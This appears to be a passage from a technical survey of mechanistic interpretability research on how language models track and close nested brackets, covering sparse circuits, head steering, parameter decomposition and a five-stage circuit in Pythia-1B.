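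Gao and colleagues found that unmatched opening brackets in a code comment made the model close a flat list with `]]`. Long nested lists made the model predict `]`, even before pruning, and these errors varied with the strength of the averaged signal. The long lists also caused errors in dense models of similar ability.

This is good evidence about the sparse model, because the researchers used the circuit to predict unfamiliar failures and then found them. It is weaker evidence about the dense models, because a head that looks up the outer bracket also loses attention weight as the context grows. Failure on long lists is therefore equally consistent with a lookup and an average. A more specific test would be to place completed pairs of brackets before the list, since they raise the density of opening brackets without changing the depth.

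Gao and colleagues also simplified the three-step circuit partly by hand. Attention in layer 3 writes to the same depth coordinate, apparently to amplify the signal from layer 2. When the researchers replaced its contribution with a linear function of layer 2's, the model's loss on code rose by 0.0007 nats per token, compared with 0.004 when they deleted it. They treated layer 3's attention as redundant, removed it and rescaled layer 2 to compensate. The circuit's six channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network, most of which play no part in this task. The researchers say their circuits don't fully meet the standard of causal scrubbing.

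Another of their weight-sparse models uses something closer to a lookup to close a Python string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. One neuron in the first MLP is active on either kind of opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double and negative for single. A head in layer 10 uses the first neuron's signal as its key and the second's as its value, so the last token attends to the opening mark and copies its type. Strings don't nest, so the head can find the right mark without using nesting depth.

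The researchers then trained a sparse model alongside a four-layer dense one, with linear maps between the two models' activations. When they changed the quotation type in the sparse circuit and mapped that change to the dense model, the dense model's probability of a single quotation mark rose sharply. They didn't run this experiment on nested lists, so the link between sparse and dense counting rests on the shared errors. Training a sparse model takes 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as training an equally capable dense one. According to OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), the sparse models are much smaller than frontier models, and large parts of them remain uninterpreted.

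### Reliable and unreliable components

In *Failure by Interference*, Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025) gave seven dense models a comment and an unfinished line of Python such as `print(str(str(454`, which needs `)))`. The models' tokenizers treat one, two, three and four closing parentheses as four different tokens. All seven models were at least 99% accurate when one or two parentheses were missing, but most failed when four were missing.

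| Model | Three missing | Four missing |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 49% | 0% |
| GPT-2 Medium | 93% | 0% |
| GPT-2 Large | 88% | 0% |
| GPT-2 XL | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 2 7B | 100% | 1% |
| CodeLlama 7B | 98% | 87% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 100% | 83% |

To find out why, Rai and colleagues passed the last-position output of each attention head and MLP neuron separately through the model's output matrix, which shows which tokens each component promotes by itself. They counted a component as reliable if it ranked the right number of parentheses above the other three at least 70% of the time in more than one of the four tasks.

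In CodeLlama, only 27 of the 1,024 heads reached 70% accuracy in one task, six did in two tasks, and one, in layer 30, did in all four. That head was almost perfect on every task, while the whole model averaged 96%. It mainly attended to the first function name whose parenthesis was still open. A comparable head in GPT-2 XL attended to an open parenthesis itself, and handled up to three.

Each neuron can do at most two of the tasks well. It adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, multiplied by a number that depends on the input, and the sign of that number determines which end of its token ranking it raises. One CodeLlama neuron promotes `)` when the number is negative and both `)))` and `))))` when it is positive, so it can't raise one of the longer endings without the other. Almost no head or neuron in any of the models promoted a token only when that token was correct.

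Rai and colleagues concluded that the models fail because unreliable components outweigh reliable ones, and tested this by strengthening the reliable ones. They ranked heads first by the number of tasks in which each was accurate, then by the F1 score of the tokens each promoted. They multiplied the outputs of the top heads by a factor between 1.1 and 2, which they chose using separate examples, and used the same heads for all four tasks.

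Strengthening ten attention heads raised GPT-2 XL's accuracy from 0% to about 100% on both the task with three missing parentheses and the task with four. Strengthening up to 60 heads brought every model to about 100% on every task, except GPT-2 Small with four missing parentheses. The researchers couldn't explain this exception. Strengthening neurons had little effect, especially in the smaller models.

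The jump from 0% to 100% is less dramatic than it sounds, because the prompts within a task differ only in a three-digit number. Each task is therefore close to a single question asked 150 times, and a slight shift in scores can turn every answer from wrong to right. Rai and colleagues acknowledge that the synthetic data may exaggerate the benefit. The prompts also contain no completed pairs, so a head could succeed by counting opening parentheses, or even the word `str`, without tracking depth in general.

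The experiment shows that the models contained usable information about the answer, but that this information had too little influence on their output. It is less clear that unreliable components outweighed it, because the researchers strengthened the reliable components without weakening the unreliable ones. The strengthened heads also act at every position, so they can change what later layers compute as well as contribute directly to the prediction of the final token.

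Steering the top 20 heads had little effect on general coding ability. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, CodeLlama solved one fewer and Pythia one more, while Llama 2's score rose from 11.6% to 17.1%.

Rai and colleagues also ranked heads by activation patching, the usual way to find a circuit. Strengthening those heads worked about as well in models with over a billion parameters, but not in smaller ones. In GPT-2 Medium, strengthening ten well-chosen heads gave about 100% accuracy, but adding five heads that patching had identified as acting at earlier positions reduced it to 4%. A head can be necessary for a computation and still do harm when its output is too large. In Pythia 6.9B, strengthening either of two non-overlapping sets of four heads brought accuracy to about 100%, so the model has more than one adequate way to produce the answer.

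*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al., 2026) splits the weight matrices of a dense four-layer language model into simpler pieces, chosen so that only a few matter for any one input. The pieces in the attention layers typically span several heads, so whole heads may not be the natural units of analysis. The paper traces circuits through these pieces for two behaviours, one of which is bracket closing.

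### Five stages in Pythia-1B

Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) describe the most detailed circuit for several bracket types in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*. They prompted Pythia-1B with "Brackets:" followed by a string from Dyck-(2, 10) or Dyck-(4, 16), and scored its predictions wherever the next token was a closing bracket. On the four-type strings, the model's top choice was right about 60% of the time, but 77% of its errors were opening brackets, which were usually legal too. Among the four closing brackets alone, the right one ranked first 86% of the time.

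Pythia-1B has 16 layers, numbered from 0, each with eight heads and an MLP, for a total of 144 components. Ji and colleagues removed each component in turn. They then started from a heavily ablated model and restored components until it recovered 80% of its original preference for the right closing bracket over a wrong one. They assigned roles to 26 components using attention patterns, probes and further patching.

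| Stage | Components |
|---|---|
| Encode the token | the MLP and all eight heads in layer 0 |
| Update the stack | the MLPs in layers 1–5, one head in layer 1 and two in layer 2 |
| Read the required type | three heads in layer 7, one in layer 9 and one in layer 14 |
| Map the type to a closing bracket | the MLP in layer 11 |
| Shape the output | the MLPs in layers 13–15 |

The order is only approximate, since a head in layer 14 still reads the bracket type after the layer-11 MLP has begun to map it. The last three MLPs reduce accuracy. Removing the directions through which any one of them affects closing brackets raised accuracy by 2.5 to 2.8 percentage points.

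For the stack itself, Ji and colleagues fitted a sum to the residual stream:

stack part ≈ b + Σᵢ (oᵢ + e(i, type of bracket i)),

where i counts the open brackets from the bottom of the stack, oᵢ marks that level i is occupied, and e(i, type) gives the type of the bracket there. Each level needs one direction for occupancy and three to separate four types, so six levels take 24 directions. This is much like the sum of unclosed brackets in the averaging solution of Wen and colleagues, which also has one vector for each combination of type and depth. The resemblance doesn't show that Pythia builds the sum by cancelling matched pairs.

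The stored stack is far from perfect. At layer 5, a probe identified the bottom bracket's type 79% of the time and the fourth bracket's 50% of the time. Guessing among four types would be right about 25% of the time.

### Removing the stack directions

To test whether the model uses this code, Ji and colleagues removed the 24 directions from the outputs of the eight components in the second stage. On 384 new strings, accuracy at closing brackets fell from 61.4% to 14.8%. When they instead removed each of five random subspaces of the same size, accuracy was between 58.4% and 62.6%.

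Removing these 24 directions is more informative than the depth ablation that Sharma and colleagues ran after the lookup in bracket-only models, because it happens before the heads that read the type and can therefore disrupt them. It doesn't separate depth from type, because the directions encode both.

Part of the fall in accuracy may also come from the model choosing opening brackets more often, which the scoring counts as wrong. Such a shift doesn't affect the difference between the scores of the right closing bracket and a wrong one. That difference fell to 37% of its normal size, so the removal destroyed much of the information about bracket type but not all. The random subspaces are a weak control, since they probably carry much less variance than the stack code.

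Ji and colleagues also tried the reverse, restricting 24 components to only the named directions, which represent the token, stack, position and answer. The model kept 76% of its preference for the right closing bracket. It kept 90% when the components were restricted instead to directions chosen only because the outputs vary most along them. The named directions therefore matter, but they leave out a fair amount of what the circuit carries.

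The reading stage concentrates less attention on the matching bracket than the two-layer matching construction does. Averaged over distances of 2 to 24 tokens, the layer-14 head gave its highest weight to the matching opening bracket in only 17.6% of cases. In the small networks of Sharma and colleagues, nearly all the weight went to that bracket. The Pythia head does respond to bracket type, however. When the researchers replaced the key at the matching position with one from a different type of bracket at the same position in another string, the average weight on the matching position fell from 0.18 to 0.06.

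### Eight heads that matter together

Removing one head at a time can be misleading, as with the eight heads in layer 0. At several points in training, Ji and colleagues removed all eight together and compared the drop in the score difference with the sum of the drops from removing each head separately.

| Training step | All eight removed | Sum of single removals |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 1.38 | −0.08 |
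| 32,000 | 2.80 | 0.08 |
| 64,000 | 2.79 | 0.70 |
| 143,000 (end) | 1.56 | 1.33 |

At step 32,000 the intact model's score difference was about 3.55, so the heads together accounted for most of it, but the effects of removing each head alone added up to almost nothing. By the end of training, the combined effect and the sum of the individual effects were close. The model's overall preference for the right bracket barely changed between these points, so the same performance came to depend on the heads differently. In layer 7, one head contributed early, another was prominent at step 3,000, and a third contributed the most of the three by the end.

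The measured effect also depends on how the heads are removed. In another test at the end of training, setting all eight heads' outputs to zero halved the score difference on synthetic strings, while replacing them with their average at each position reduced it by only 4%. Much of what the heads supply is therefore the same for every string at a given position and has little to do with which brackets the string contains.

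In the untrained network, a probe at layer 2 already predicted nesting depth with an R² of 0.86 on strings with two bracket types. By contrast, the R² for predicting the distance back to the latest unmatched opening bracket rose from 0.03 to 0.68 during training. A successful depth probe in a language model is therefore poor evidence that the model has learned a bracket mechanism.

### Brackets in natural text

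Ji and colleagues found the circuit on synthetic strings, then tested the same directions on brackets in natural contexts.

| Input | Closing brackets scored | Intact | Stack directions removed | Answer directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 5,493 | 60.1% | 20.9% | 34.1% |
| Natural | 177 | 83.6% | 58.2% | 76.8% |

The stack directions still matter in natural text, but less than in synthetic strings. The drop is larger for the answer directions, which separate the four closing brackets in the output. Removing them lowered accuracy by 26 points on synthetic strings and by about 7 points on natural ones, or about 12 of the 177 brackets. Pythia may have other ways to choose a bracket in ordinary text, where the surrounding words and code give clues that a bare string of brackets lacks.

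The importance of individual heads carried over least from synthetic strings to natural text. Across 12 points in training, the median correlation between the rankings of heads by the effect of removing them was 0.27, compared with 0.81 for MLPs. In the paper's main comparison, the rank correlation between the effect of removing a component and how tightly the task constrains its weights also fell, from 0.64 on synthetic strings to 0.16 on natural text. Searching for a circuit on natural brackets from the start, with many more than 177 of them, would show whether Pythia uses different heads on natural text or whether the synthetic prompts elicit a mechanism it seldom needs.
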